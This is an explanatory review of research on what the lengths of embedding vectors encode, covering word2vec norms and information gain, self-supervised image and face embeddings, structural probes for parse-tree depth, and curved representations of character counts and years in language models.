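Wilson and Schakel (2015), in *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings*, separated the effects of frequency and context by altering the training text, 482 million words of Wikipedia. To vary frequency alone, they replaced every occurrence of a word such as "squad" with one of several artificial words, chosen at random. SQUAD_1 replaced about half of the occurrences, SQUAD_2 about a quarter, and so on, so the artificial words differed in frequency but had roughly the same contexts.

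They did this for eight randomly chosen words and for "the". In every case the norm rose roughly linearly with frequency, and the lines for different words rarely crossed. Frequency therefore affects the norm even when the contexts stay the same.

In the second experiment, Wilson and Schakel held frequency fixed. They split each of eight words into seven equally frequent versions and scattered a share of each version's occurrences at random through the text. The share rose from zero to one across the versions in steps of a sixth. As it rose, the vector's norm fell roughly linearly. The vector's direction changed only moderately until all the occurrences were random, at which point it was almost perpendicular to the original.

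As a control, they also inserted a meaningless word, VOID, at random positions in the text and split it into versions of different frequency. The vectors for all the versions had a norm of about 2.5. Higher frequency therefore lengthened the vectors of words with characteristic contexts, but not the vectors of VOID, which had none.

A word that gives no information about its neighbours, such as VOID, has a short vector, but not a zero vector. If the norm is to measure how distinctive a word's contexts are, the natural origin is therefore the vector for VOID.

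Wilson and Schakel tested CBOW, one version of word2vec, with one group of settings. CBOW also learns a second vector for each word, which most users discard. The norms of these second vectors behaved very differently, so the relation depends on which vector one measures.

### Information gain

Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, give a precise definition of what the norm tracks. Let p(w′) be the share of the whole text made up by the word w′, and let p(w′|w) be its share among the neighbours of the word w. Oyama and colleagues counted words up to ten positions away as neighbours. The information gain of w is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions:

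KL(w) = Σ p(w′|w) log [p(w′|w) / p(w′)]

Suppose a text contains only two possible neighbours, each making up half of it. A word with the same even split among its neighbours has an information gain of 0. With a split of 75 to 25, the gain is 0.75 log 1.5 + 0.25 log 0.5, or 0.13 in natural logarithms. If only one of the two ever appears next to the word, the gain is log 2, or 0.69.

The connection with the norm comes from the training objective. The version of word2vec in this theory, called skip-gram, learns a vector u_w for each word and a vector v_w′ for each possible neighbour. During training it has to distinguish each true neighbour from ν random words, drawn from a distribution q. If training is perfect, the vectors satisfy

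p(w′|w) = ν q(w′) exp(⟨u_w, v_w′⟩)

Inner products determine probabilities, so a word with unusual neighbours must have inner products that differ strongly from the ordinary ones, which a longer vector can produce.

To turn this into a formula, let u₀ be the vector whose predicted neighbours match the overall word frequencies p(w′). The information gain is zero when u_w = u₀ and cannot go below zero, so it has a minimum there. Near a minimum the first-order term vanishes, and the leading term is quadratic:

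2 KL(w) ≈ (u_w − u₀)ᵀ G (u_w − u₀)

G is the covariance matrix of the neighbour vectors, weighted by word frequency. The right-hand side is the squared distance from u₀ to u_w after G stretches some directions more than others. If G stretched all directions equally, information gain would be proportional to the squared norm of u_w − u₀. Oyama and colleagues also show that the average word vector can approximate u₀.

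This formula also fits the noise experiment. If a share α of a word's occurrences is random, the difference between the word frequencies among its neighbours and those overall is multiplied by 1 − α. For small differences, information gain is then multiplied by (1 − α)², so the distance from u₀ is multiplied by 1 − α and therefore falls linearly with α. Wilson and Schakel also found a linear fall, although they used CBOW and measured norms from zero.

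Oyama and colleagues tested the theory on text8, a collection of 17 million words. They estimated u₀ from the vectors of "the", "of" and "and". The theory predicts a slope of 1 between the two sides of the formula, and they found 0.909. With the average word vector in place of u₀, the slope was 1.384. Even without any shift or stretching, the squared norm followed information gain closely. Among the 1,820 words that occur more than 1,000 times, R² was 0.831, compared with about 0.4 when they used the logarithm of frequency instead.

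The theory assumes perfect training, and the relation can fail when the model is not trained enough. On 2.4 billion words of Wikipedia, the linear relation appeared after 100 passes through the text but not after 10. After 10 passes, words with fewer than 100 occurrences had shorter vectors. Oyama and colleagues note that Schakel and Wilson's plot has the same shape and attribute the short vectors of rare words to incomplete training.

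Incomplete training might also explain why frequency mattered when Wilson and Schakel held contexts fixed. Under the skip-gram theory, the vectors of words with the same neighbours should satisfy the same equations whatever the words' frequencies, so training should eventually give them the same length. These papers contain no equivalent derivation for CBOW, so this explanation is uncertain.

### Separating informativeness from frequency

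Estimates of information gain are too high for rare words. A word that occurs ten times has at most 200 neighbours within ten positions. Such a small sample differs from the overall word frequencies by chance, even if the word has no characteristic contexts.

Oyama and colleagues measured this error by shuffling all the words in the text, which preserves each word's frequency but destroys the real associations between words. Any information gain that remains is sampling error, so they averaged it over ten shuffles and subtracted the average from the original estimates. Retraining the embeddings on each shuffled text would have taken too long, so to correct the norms they grouped words by frequency and subtracted from each squared norm the value at the third percentile of its group.

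They then used the norms to decide which of two related words is broader. For example, "cat" is broader than "munchkin", a breed of cat. A broader word should occur in more varied contexts and have a shorter vector. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions, averaged over four datasets.

| Measure | Broader word is more frequent | Broader word is less frequent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
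| Frequency alone | 100.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 |
| Squared norm | 94.1 | 24.9 | 59.5 |
| Squared norm, corrected | 75.9 | 61.8 | 68.8 |
| Information gain, corrected | 65.9 | 62.9 | 64.4 |

The uncorrected norm mostly followed frequency. When the broader word was less frequent, it did much worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. After the correction, it did better than guessing in both columns, which is good evidence that the norm carries information beyond frequency. The remaining gap between the columns suggests that the correction did not fully remove the influence of frequency.

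The correction also helped to distinguish proper nouns from verbs. A randomly chosen proper noun had a larger squared norm than a randomly chosen verb 65.6 per cent of the time before the correction and 84.2 per cent of the time after it.

### From word vectors to language models

Oyama and colleagues extended their derivation to language models because these also convert inner products into probabilities. Here, u is the vector of one token in a particular sentence. Its information gain measures how much the probabilities that the model assigns to words at that position differ from the average probabilities. As a practical substitute for u₀, they used the token vector with the lowest information gain.

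They ran 2,000 sentences through four models and measured how well the squared distance from u₀ predicted information gain. The second column uses the average vector as the origin and applies the stretching by G.

| Model | R², distance from u₀ | R², after centring and stretching |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.183 | 0.003 |
| RoBERTa | 0.557 | 0.196 |
| GPT-2 | 0.054 | 0.431 |
| Llama 2 | 0.112 | 0.127 |

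Oyama and colleagues conclude that an approximately linear relation appears to hold overall, but these values are far below the 0.831 for word2vec, and the stretching the theory requires made the fit worse in two of the models. They also report cosines of 0.81 to 0.98 between squared distance and information gain. These are weak evidence because the means were not subtracted first. The lists (9, 10, 11) and (11, 10, 9) have a cosine of 0.99 even though one rises exactly as the other falls.

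One likely reason for the poor fit is that the quadratic formula holds only near u₀. When a language model gives one word a probability of 99 per cent, its prediction is far from the average word frequencies, so the terms the formula leaves out may be large.

Even a perfect fit would not show that the norm in the residual stream encodes information gain. The derivation concerns the vector that the output layer receives, and in models such as Llama 2 the final normalisation gives this vector a fixed length R, apart from learned scaling. The squared distance between two such vectors is 2R²(1 − cos θ), which depends only on the angle θ between them, so "distance from u₀" mostly measures direction in these models.

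Llama 2, the newest of the four, dates from 2023. The results give little reason to assume that the close relation in word2vec carries over to current language models.

### How training on direction lengthens vectors

Word2vec's predictions depend on the lengths of its vectors, so training can adjust the lengths to improve them. Many image networks, however, are trained with a loss that depends only on the direction of the embeddings, which gives no obvious reason for the norm to carry information. In self-supervised learning, for example, a network often receives two altered copies of the same picture, such as two different crops, and training turns their embeddings towards the same direction.

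Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, analyse why the norm still changes. If z is an embedding and L is the loss, then L(c z) = L(z) for every positive c. Moving along z therefore does not change the loss, so the gradient g has no component in that direction and must be perpendicular to z. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

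z′ = z − η g, and therefore ‖z′‖² = ‖z‖² + η²‖g‖²

by Pythagoras' theorem. The norm grows whenever the gradient is not zero. For a loss equal to the negative cosine between z and its partner, the length of the gradient is sin φ / ‖z‖, where φ is the angle between them.

For example, suppose z = (2, 0), its partner points along (0.6, 0.8), and the learning rate is 1. The cosine between z and its partner is 0.6. The part of the partner's direction perpendicular to z is (0, 0.8), and dividing it by the norm of z gives a step of (0, 0.4). This step moves z to (2, 0.4), which raises its norm to 2.04 and the cosine to 0.745.

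From (4, 0), the step is only (0, 0.2). The norm grows from 4 to 4.005 and the cosine rises to 0.639. Doubling the norm cuts the improvement in the cosine to about a quarter, because the gradient is half as long and a step of a given length turns a longer vector less.

If η and φ stayed constant and the partner kept pace, repeating the step T times would give approximately

r⁴ ≈ r₀⁴ + 2 η² sin²φ · T

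where r₀ is the initial norm. Under these conditions, the norm works as a rough counter of training steps, but a very compressed one. Once the initial norm is negligible, doubling r takes about 16 times as many steps.

A vector that keeps pointing in the wrong direction receives larger gradients, so it grows faster than one that already matches its partner. A large norm could therefore come from frequent exposure or from persistent errors, and the derivation alone does not show which effect dominates.

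The argument also assumes that training can move each vector freely, but an image network computes all its embeddings from shared weights, so a weight change that would lengthen one embedding may shorten another. Draganov and colleagues found that embeddings could shrink during training with SimSiam, one of the two main methods they studied, even without weight decay. They attribute this to the shared weights.

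Weight decay counteracts the growth more directly. If it multiplies a free vector by 1 − ηλ at every step, the norm r settles where growth and shrinkage balance, at about r⁴ = η sin²φ / (2λ). If the vector receives a gradient in only a share p of the steps, the right-hand side is multiplied by p. The norm then reflects how often the example appears rather than its total number of appearances.

### Familiar pictures and uncertain ones

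Draganov and colleagues first looked for an effect of exposure by training a small network on artificial data with four classes. They found that embeddings in crowded regions had larger norms. When they made some classes more common than others, those classes had larger average norms, as the growth argument predicts if frequent exposure dominates.

They then trained SimSiam and another self-supervised method, SimCLR, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. Unseen CIFAR-10 test pictures had slightly smaller norms than the training pictures. Pictures from CIFAR-100, which has a hundred different categories, had much smaller norms. The pattern also held when they trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, so the difference is not simply due to one collection's pictures always producing short vectors.

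Draganov and colleagues also divided the embeddings into groups by norm and classified each picture by the labels of its nearest neighbours. Accuracy rose steadily with the norm in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a subset of ImageNet. The classifier compared only the embeddings' directions, so it could not have used the norm.

In a version of CIFAR-10 with about 50 human labels for each test picture, people also agreed more about the pictures whose embeddings had larger norms. Draganov and colleagues interpret the norm as the network's confidence. The norm at least indicates how reliable the embedding's direction is, but an embedding could be short because the picture is unfamiliar, blurred or ambiguous, and the norm does not show which.

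Their experiments on training speed provide causal evidence that the norm affects how quickly a network like SimSiam learns, even though the loss does not depend on it. When they divided all of SimSiam's initial weights by 8, which makes the initial embeddings shorter, accuracy after 100 passes through the ImageNet subset with standard weight decay was 50.2 per cent instead of 40.5. These experiments do not show that the finished network uses the norm as a measure of confidence.

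### Training the norm to follow face quality

Face recognition provides evidence against a universal link between norm and reliability. ArcFace, a widely used method, trains a network to place images of the same person close to a common direction, the class centre, using a loss that does not depend on the norm. In *MagFace*, Meng, Zhao and colleagues (2021) found that the ArcFace embeddings of easy images, those close to their class centre, had widely varying norms. Hard images, those farther from the centre, did not have particularly short vectors, and their smallest norms were larger than the smallest norms among easy images.

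Persistent errors could explain this result, because hard images keep receiving large gradients. Draganov and colleagues cite earlier work by Scott, Kirchhof and their colleagues that found the opposite in other networks, where images with large norms represented their classes well and unfamiliar images had smaller norms. So whether the norm reflects image quality without special training depends on the network and the loss.

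Meng and colleagues made the relation reliable by putting the norm into the loss. Let a be the norm of an image's embedding, θ its angle from the correct class centre, and θ_j its angle from the centre for another person j. The MagFace loss for one image is

L = −log [e^(s cos(θ + m(a))) / (e^(s cos(θ + m(a))) + Σ_j e^(s cos θ_j))] + λ g(a)

Here s and λ are constants. The margin m(a) is added to the angle, which makes the image harder to classify. Increasing the embedding's norm raises this margin but lowers the penalty g(a).

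A larger margin adds little to the loss for a clear image close to its class centre, so the loss is lowest at a large norm. It adds more for a blurred image far from the centre, so the best norm is smaller. Meng and colleagues prove that, if λ is large enough, each image has a single best norm within the permitted range. This norm increases as the image gets closer to its own class centre and farther from the others. Training requires no quality labels, so "quality" here means how easily the network can recognise the person.

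To test the result, Meng and colleagues sorted 100,000 face images into eight groups by norm and averaged the faces in each group. The averages became more detailed as the norm increased, because images with large norms tended to show clearer faces facing the camera. Images with norms around 15 contained no face or only a very noisy one.

They also discarded the images with the smallest norms and measured how often the system failed to match two pictures of the same person. On three collections of faces, this reduced errors more consistently than discarding images by the other quality measures they tried. It worked even when the system used ArcFace embeddings for matching, so the MagFace norm was measuring something that wasn't specific to MagFace embeddings.

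A recognition system can also use the norm to combine several images of the same person. The usual method scales each embedding to length 1 before adding them. Adding the unscaled MagFace embeddings instead gives more weight to the clearer images. On IJB-C, a difficult face dataset, this raised the share of true matches accepted from 89.26 to 90.24 per cent, with the threshold set to accept one in a million non-matching pairs.

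### Exposure, distinctiveness and reliability

The face results show most directly that these norms do not measure a physical quantity of the subject. The MagFace norm usually falls when someone turns away from the camera, although the person has not changed.

The same is true of words. Two of the words with the highest information gains in text8 are "dicrostonyx" (10.31), a genus of lemmings, and "stenella" (10.24), a genus of dolphins. A dolphin weighs roughly a thousand times as much as a lemming, yet the gains are nearly equal. Both names are rare and appear in specialised contexts, and the uncorrected estimates are probably too high for both.

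A physical quantity can still correlate with an embedding's norm indirectly, because people may write about large animals or bright stars more often or in more distinctive contexts. The direction of such an effect is hard to predict, since more frequent names lay slightly closer to the centre on the map of the sky. Wilson and Schakel's method suggests a direct test, which is to change only the distances stated in the training text, retrain the network, and check whether the norms follow the new distances.

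## Parse-tree depth as a squared norm

The best-known claim that a norm encodes a quantity in a language model is about the depth of a word in a sentence's parse tree. Researchers can read this depth quite accurately from the squared norm of the word's representation, but only after applying a linear map fitted to annotated trees. The map selects which directions count towards the norm, so this method can recover depth even from a network that stores it along a single direction.

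### Tree distance and depth

A dependency tree links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on, called its head. In "The cats in cities chase the mice", the verb "chase" is the root, and "cats" and "mice" depend on it directly. A word's depth is the number of links between it and the root.

| Word | The | cats | in | cities | chase | the | mice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

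The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path that joins them. The path from "in" to "mice" runs through "cities", "cats" and "chase", so their distance is 4.

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, proposed one probe for each of these numbers. Both multiply the hidden states by a matrix B and leave the network itself unchanged:

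‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² ≈ tree distance between words i and j

‖B h_i‖² ≈ depth of word i

Each probe has its own B. For the depth probe, gradient descent looks for the B that minimises

Σ_sentences (1/n) Σ_i | depth(i) − ‖B h_i‖² |

where n is the number of words in the sentence. The loss for the distance probe has the same form, but averages over all n² pairs of words.

The choice of origin matters only for the depth probe. Adding the same vector to every hidden state leaves h_i − h_j unchanged, so distances stay the same, but it changes ‖B h_i‖². The depth probe has no constant term, so B has to map the root of every sentence close to zero.

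### How well the depth probe works

Hewitt and Manning tested two language models, the recurrent network ELMo and the transformer BERT, on sentences from the Wall Street Journal. They measured how often the root received the smallest predicted depth. They also calculated the Spearman correlation between true and predicted depth within each sentence and averaged it over sentences of 5 to 50 words.

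| Input | Roots found (%) | Correlation with depth |
|---|---|---|
| Words treated as a left-to-right chain | 2.9 | 0.27 |
| ELMo word vectors without context | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| The same vectors, averaged with their neighbours | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| The same vectors, after an untrained recurrent layer | 64.4 | 0.75 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 86.5 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 88.0 | 0.87 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 90.1 | 0.89 |

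The first four rows are baselines. Word vectors without context reach 0.56, probably because verbs tend to be near the root and articles far from it. A recurrent layer with random weights raises this to 0.75 by mixing in information from the surrounding words. Much of the correlation therefore does not depend on learned syntax, but the trained layers add a further 0.12 to 0.14 and identify the root far more often.

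The depth probe is useful for parsing because the distance probe can show that "cats" and "chase" are linked but not which of them is the head. Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues combined the two probes in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) by allowing links only from a shallower word to a deeper one. With a multilingual version of BERT, this method identified the correct head for over 79 per cent of words in some languages, but only about 52 per cent in Turkish and 51 per cent in Chinese.

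They also showed that depth depends partly on convention. The depths in the example follow Universal Dependencies, a common annotation standard. A variant of this standard makes "cities" depend on "in", which swaps the depths of the two words. English trees average 3.48 in height under Universal Dependencies and 5.11 under the variant. Averaged over 13 languages, the probes recovered the standard trees better, by 3 percentage points at BERT's seventh layer, though Basque and Turkish were among the exceptions.

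### Depth and the norm of the whole vector

Ek and Ilinykh, in *Vector Norms as an Approximation of Syntactic Complexity*, tested norms without any learned map. For 1,000 sentences translated into 20 languages, they correlated the average norm of each sentence's tokens with the average parse-tree depth of its words. The mean correlation across languages was 0.62 in multilingual BERT but only 0.19 in XLM-R, a similar model trained on more data. In XLM-R it was 0.06 for English, 0.00 for Portuguese and −0.14 for Indonesian. The norm of XLM-R's special token for the whole sentence tended to fall as sentences became more complex, with a correlation of −0.39.

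These correlations are across sentences, so they do not show that deeper words within a sentence have longer vectors. Sentence length is also a confound, since longer sentences tend to have deeper trees, and Ek and Ilinykh did not hold it fixed.

BERT and XLM-R also apply LayerNorm at the end of each layer, so the norm of a token's state depends only on the state's direction before that step. BERT's high scores on the depth probe therefore reflect length within a subspace, which can vary even when the whole vector's length is fixed.

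### What the orthogonal probe adds

Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, split B into a rotation and a set of weights. Any matrix can be written as B = U D Vᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and D is diagonal. Multiplying by U does not change a vector's length, so U drops out of the squared norm:

‖B h‖² = Σ_k s_k² (v_k · h)²

The v_k are perpendicular directions, and the s_k are the weights on the diagonal of D. The depth probe is a weighted sum of squared projections. Limisiewicz and Mareček trained the directions and weights directly, with a penalty that keeps the directions perpendicular. On BERT-large, their probe's correlation with depth was 0.858, compared with 0.856 for the original probe. For distance, the correlations were 0.842 and 0.843. Their probe also scored lower on randomly generated trees, which showed that the constraint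 reduced overfitting.

Removing the rotation and allowing only a weight for each original entry of the hidden state lowered the correlation with depth to 0.459. The norm of the whole vector is the special case in which all these weights are equal. Much of the probe's success therefore comes from the rotation, which determines the directions.

Norm probes also predicted other quantities from the same hidden states, including a word's position in the sentence (correlation 0.983) and its depth in WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific (correlation 0.882). To compare the subspaces, Limisiewicz and Mareček trained all the probes together on a shared set of directions, with separate weights for each probe. At layer 16, the syntactic depth probe used 62 directions and the WordNet depth probe used 20, with none in common. The position probe used 14, 10 of which the syntactic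 depth probe also used.

The squared norm of a hidden state therefore tracks different quantities depending on which directions the probe selects. Saying that "the norm" encodes depth leaves out which directions were used. The overlap with position is also a reason for caution, since a word's position in the sentence gives some information about its depth.

### A linear code can pass a norm probe

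The following example does not come from any of these papers. Suppose a network stores depth d along one direction, so that the projection of the hidden state h on that direction rises by a fixed amount with each level of the tree. A matrix B with a single row can map h to 0.7 + 0.33d, where the constant 0.7 can come from a component that all hidden states share. The squared norm of Bh is then (0.7 + 0.33d)².

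| Depth d | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection, 0.7 + 0.33d | 0.70 | 1.03 | 1.36 | 1.69 | 2.02 |
| Squared norm | 0.49 | 1.06 | 1.85 | 2.86 | 4.08 |

From depth 1 to depth 4, the squared norm is within 0.15 of the true depth. It curves upwards, reaching 11.2 at depth 8, but this doesn't affect a Spearman correlation, which depends only on rank order. The squared norm puts all the words in the right order and gives the root the smallest value, so both of Hewitt and Manning's scores would be perfect, even though depth is stored entirely in a signed projection.

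In a genuine norm code, by contrast, the length of a word's projected vector would encode its depth, and its direction within the subspace could vary freely. Two words at depth 4 could have the vectors (2, 0) and (−2, 0). Both have a squared norm of 4, but no linear formula could assign a depth of 4 to both and 0 to a root at (0, 0).

One way to tell the codes apart is to predict depth with a linear regression, w · h + b. If the regression does as well as the full norm probe, the squared norm adds nothing. If the full probe does better, its extra capacity might explain the gap, because for BERT-large its matrix B has about a million parameters and the regression has only 1,025. A fair comparison is therefore with a norm probe whose matrix has a single row, which has 1,024 parameters.

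Neither Hewitt and Manning nor Limisiewicz and Mareček report a linear regression on depth, but one of Limisiewicz and Mareček's experiments comes close. They added a penalty that pushed as many of the weights s_k as possible to zero.

| Directions kept | Correlation with depth |
|---|---|
| 137 | 0.858 |
| 26 | 0.856 |
| 2 | 0.832 |
| 1 | 0.822 |

With one direction, the squared norm is the square of a single projection, as in the illustration. If that projection has the same sign for every word in a sentence, the unsquared projection puts the words in the same order or exactly the reverse, so a linear probe would also reach 0.822. Limisiewicz and Mareček do not report the signs. If the signs are mixed, with shallow words near zero and deep words on both sides, the norm could still encode depth along one direction. A linear code seems more likely to explain most of the score, but the published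 numbers are not enough to confirm this.

### Why squares fit a tree

Hewitt and Manning's probes, however, worked consistently better with squared lengths than with ordinary ones, which is evidence against depth being stored along one direction. If it were, an ordinary norm should fit better, because B could rescale the projection to equal d exactly, whereas a squared norm could only approximate d.

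The advantage of squares would be explained if the root were at zero and each link in the tree added a step of length 1, perpendicular to all the other steps. In the example sentence, "cats" would then be at e₁, "cities" at e₁ + e₂, "in" at e₁ + e₂ + e₃ and "mice" at e₄. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared norm of "in" would be 3, which is its depth, and its squared distance from "mice" would be 4, which is the number of links between them. PAIR, a research group at Google, calls this layout a Pythagorean embedding and concludes that BERT's word vectors approximate it after the distance probe maps them.

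Even this layout does not guarantee that depth is stored only in the norm. If every step goes in the positive direction along its own fixed axis, the sum of the coordinates also equals depth, so a linear probe can read it. A linear probe would fail while the squared norm still worked only if the steps varied in sign from sentence to sentence. Hewitt and Manning leave the reason for the advantage open and suggest that squared lengths may simply give better gradients during training.

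### The polar probe

Direction can also be used, instead of the depth probe, to find out which of two linked words is the head. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) did this with a polar probe in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*. The probe uses the difference between two word vectors, s = h_i − h_j. The length of B s indicates whether the words are linked, and its direction indicates the type of link, such as subject or object.

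Training combines the distance loss with a second loss, weighted ten times as heavily, that compares pairs of links s and s′:

average of (cos(B s, B s′) − t)², where t = 1 for links of the same type and 0 for links of different types

Links of the same type should therefore point the same way, and links of different types should be perpendicular. To classify a new link, the probe computes its cosine with the average direction of each type. The sign of the cosine shows which word is the head, because swapping the words turns s into −s.

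The directions separated link types well. With the polar probe, two links of the same type had a higher cosine than two of different types 95 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for the original distance probe and 80 per cent for the hidden states without a probe. For a polar probe trained on a network with random weights, the figure was 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

A stricter score requires the link, head and type to all be correct. At layer 16, the polar probe scored 70.2 per cent on BERT-large, 62.9 on Llama-2-7b and 60.6 on Mistral-7B. In Llama-2-7b it worked best with 128 dimensions. It found unlabelled links about as well as the distance probe, so adding the types did not disrupt the distances.

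Length plays a small part in this scheme. The distance loss pushes the squared length of every link toward 1, whatever the link's type. This length is measured from one word to another, so it doesn't determine the norm of either word's vector. The sign of a cosine identifies the head, so a parser no longer needs the depth norm.

### Distances in recent models

In *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, Chen and Chin (2026) applied the distance probe to 13 language models with 1 to 27 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They compared questions such as "What did she see him eat?", "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she think he ate?" In all three, the subject and verb of the inner clause are directly linked, so their tree distance is 1.

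The probe's distance nevertheless changed with the type of clause. Compared with the "see" questions, the subject and verb were closer together in the "think" questions and farther apart in the "expect" questions, at most layers of every model. The shifts were about 0.1 to 0.5. Average distances in the "see" questions were around 2 to 3, although the true distances between the tested word pairs were 1 and 2.

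Chen and Chin explain the pattern with a theory of syntax in which sentences are built in stages called phases, and words that share a completed phase are more tightly connected. Whether or not this explanation is right, a probe trained only on tree distance also picks up other differences between sentences, so its squared length does not measure tree distance alone.

### Do models use these subspaces?

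Chen and Chin also replaced the main verb's internal representation with the one from a question with a different type of clause, without changing the words whose distances they measured. They then measured the distance between the inner subject and its verb and the distance between "what" and the inner subject. In 8 of the 13 models, the replacement moved these distances in opposite directions, as their theory predicts. The main verb's representation therefore affects the geometry of later words. Chen and Chin leave open whether the models' behaviour relies on that geometry.

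*What if This Modified That?* (2021) used trained probes to edit word vectors to match a different parse of an ambiguous sentence, then measured how the model's predictions changed. With a three-layer distance probe, edits towards a parse that implied a plural made plural words more likely. In another sentence, such edits moved a model's predictions for a missing word from "it" and "they" towards nouns and adverbs.

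This is evidence that models use some of the syntactic information such a probe finds. It is weaker evidence about norms, because the effect came from a more flexible distance probe than Hewitt and Manning's, and the edits could change both the direction and the length of a vector.

To test whether the network uses the depth norm, an intervention would have to change either the norm or the linear code for depth while holding the other fixed. Doubling the component of the state in the depth subspace would not do this, because it would also double any linear projection within the subspace. A better test would hold the best linear readout of depth fixed and rescale only the directions in the subspace perpendicular to it. If the network used the norm, its output should change as if the word had moved up or down the tree. Another test would reverse the sign of the whole component, which preserves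 its norm but turns a projection of 1.69 into −1.69. If the network used only the norm, it should then behave as if the word's depth had not changed.

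## Character counts, years and numbers along curves

A network can also store a quantity as a position on a curve. If every point of the curve is equally far from the origin, the vector's direction changes as the quantity grows, while its norm stays the same. Language models represent the number of characters in a line, the years of a century and, at least partly, ordinary numbers in roughly this way.

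### Counting characters in a line

Many documents break their lines at a fixed width. To predict the next line break, a model needs the number of characters already in the line, the document's line width, and the length of the next word. Its input is tokens, so it has to work these numbers out. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They rewrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters in steps of five. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

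Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 hidden states for each number of characters since the last line break, from 1 to 150, and computed the principal components of the 150 averages. It took six components to capture 95 per cent of the variance, whereas a straight line would need only one. In these six dimensions, the averages form a twisting curve, ordered by count. Even so, a linear regression on the hidden state after layer 1 predicts the count with an R² of 0.985.

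The researchers also found ten features that each respond to a range of counts, for example 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. At most counts, two of them are active. The ranges widen as the count rises, so the representation is more precise for small counts than for large ones. Probes trained to pick the exact count had a typical error of 5 characters.

### Position and strength

A curved feature still has a scale, as Gurnee and colleagues point out. This is the strength ρ from the framework of Modell and colleagues. A feature with one fixed direction v occupies a ray, the set of points ρv with ρ ≥ 0. A feature whose value t moves along a curve c(t) occupies all the points

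ρ c(t), with ρ ≥ 0

which form a surface that shrinks to a point at the origin, like a cone. If all points of c(t) have the same norm, the direction gives the value t and the distance from the origin gives the strength ρ. The vectors 0.5 c(42) and 2 c(42) both represent a count of 42, but the second represents it four times as strongly. The origin here is the point where the feature contributes nothing, not necessarily the average state.

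Gurnee and colleagues describe this distance as the model's confidence in its count. This is an interpretation rather than a measurement, because they list the handling of uncertainty among the questions they did not study.

### Why a straight line gets crowded

Gurnee and colleagues describe how a single attention head could count characters by adding up token lengths and producing a vector whose norm is proportional to the count. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the outputs of each important first-layer head lie nearly along a ray, but their sum across heads lies along a curve.

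Normalisation layers are one reason to represent values along a curve rather than a straight line. Suppose a network stores the values 1 to 10 as the points (1, 0), (2, 0), …, (10, 0). Scaling each vector to length 1 turns all ten into (1, 0), so the values are lost. Adding the same second component to every point, as in (1, 5), (2, 5), …, (10, 5), keeps the directions distinct, but neighbouring directions get closer together as the values grow. Ten values spaced 36 degrees apart on a circle around the origin stay evenly spaced after scaling.

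| Layout of the ten values | Distance from 1 to 2 after scaling | Distance from 9 to 10 after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Ray from the origin | 0 | 0 |
| Ray with a shared component of 5 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Circle around the origin | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Extending the ray doesn't help much, because even an infinite straight line covers at most 180 degrees of directions. A circle has limits too. It puts the last value next to the first, which suits months but not counts, and 150 values on a circle are only 0.04 apart. Bending the curve through more dimensions makes room. For example, let t make one full turn over the 150 values in

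c(t) = (cos t, sin t, cos 5t, sin 5t) / √2

Every point still has norm 1, but neighbouring points are now 0.15 apart. The faster circle adds ripples to the slower one. The curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku is less regular, but sinusoidal components explained at most 10 per cent less of its variance than the same number of principal components. Principal components explain the most variance possible for a given number of components.

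### Comparing the count with the line width

A curve also makes it easier to compare two quantities. An attention head scores an earlier token by the inner product of two vectors, one computed from the current token and one from the earlier token. If both the count i and the line width k lay on rays, this score would be proportional to i · k. It would rise whenever either number rose and would not peak when the line was nearly full. If both lie on a circle, at angles θ_i and θ_k, a head can rotate one of them by an angle φ, which gives a score proportional to

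cos(θ_i + φ − θ_k)

This score is highest when the width exceeds the count by a fixed amount, whatever the width.

Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that each attend to the previous line break when the current line is a certain number of characters short of the limit. One of these heads produces similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining, but several heads with different offsets together distinguish all the relevant values. Late in the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't.

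Two interventions support this account. When the researchers set the components in the count subspace to zero, the model's prediction error rose substantially only where the next token was a line break. They also edited the state at the end of a line with 42 characters, by subtracting the average vector for 42 and adding the average for another count:

h′ = h − μ₄₂ + μ_c

Doing this within the six dimensions alone, at three early layers, was enough to change whether the model broke the line, so the model uses this subspace. But the two averages can differ in length as well as direction, and Gurnee and colleagues don't report scaling the vector while keeping its position on the curve fixed. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the curve as a whole but doesn't test the norm separately.

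### Years without their norms

Modell and colleagues' study of years shows how much direction encodes without the norm, because they rescaled their vectors to length 1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a hidden state into many separate features, to isolate the part about years in GPT-2 small's hidden states for 1900 to 1999. They then linked each rescaled vector to its ten nearest neighbours and ranked the vectors by the length of the shortest route from 1900 through these links.

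The ranking matched the true order almost perfectly, with a Spearman correlation above 0.99 and a Kendall correlation of 0.97, which means that about 98.5 per cent of pairs were in the right order. Because the norms were discarded, this order comes from direction, although the norms could also have carried some information about the year.

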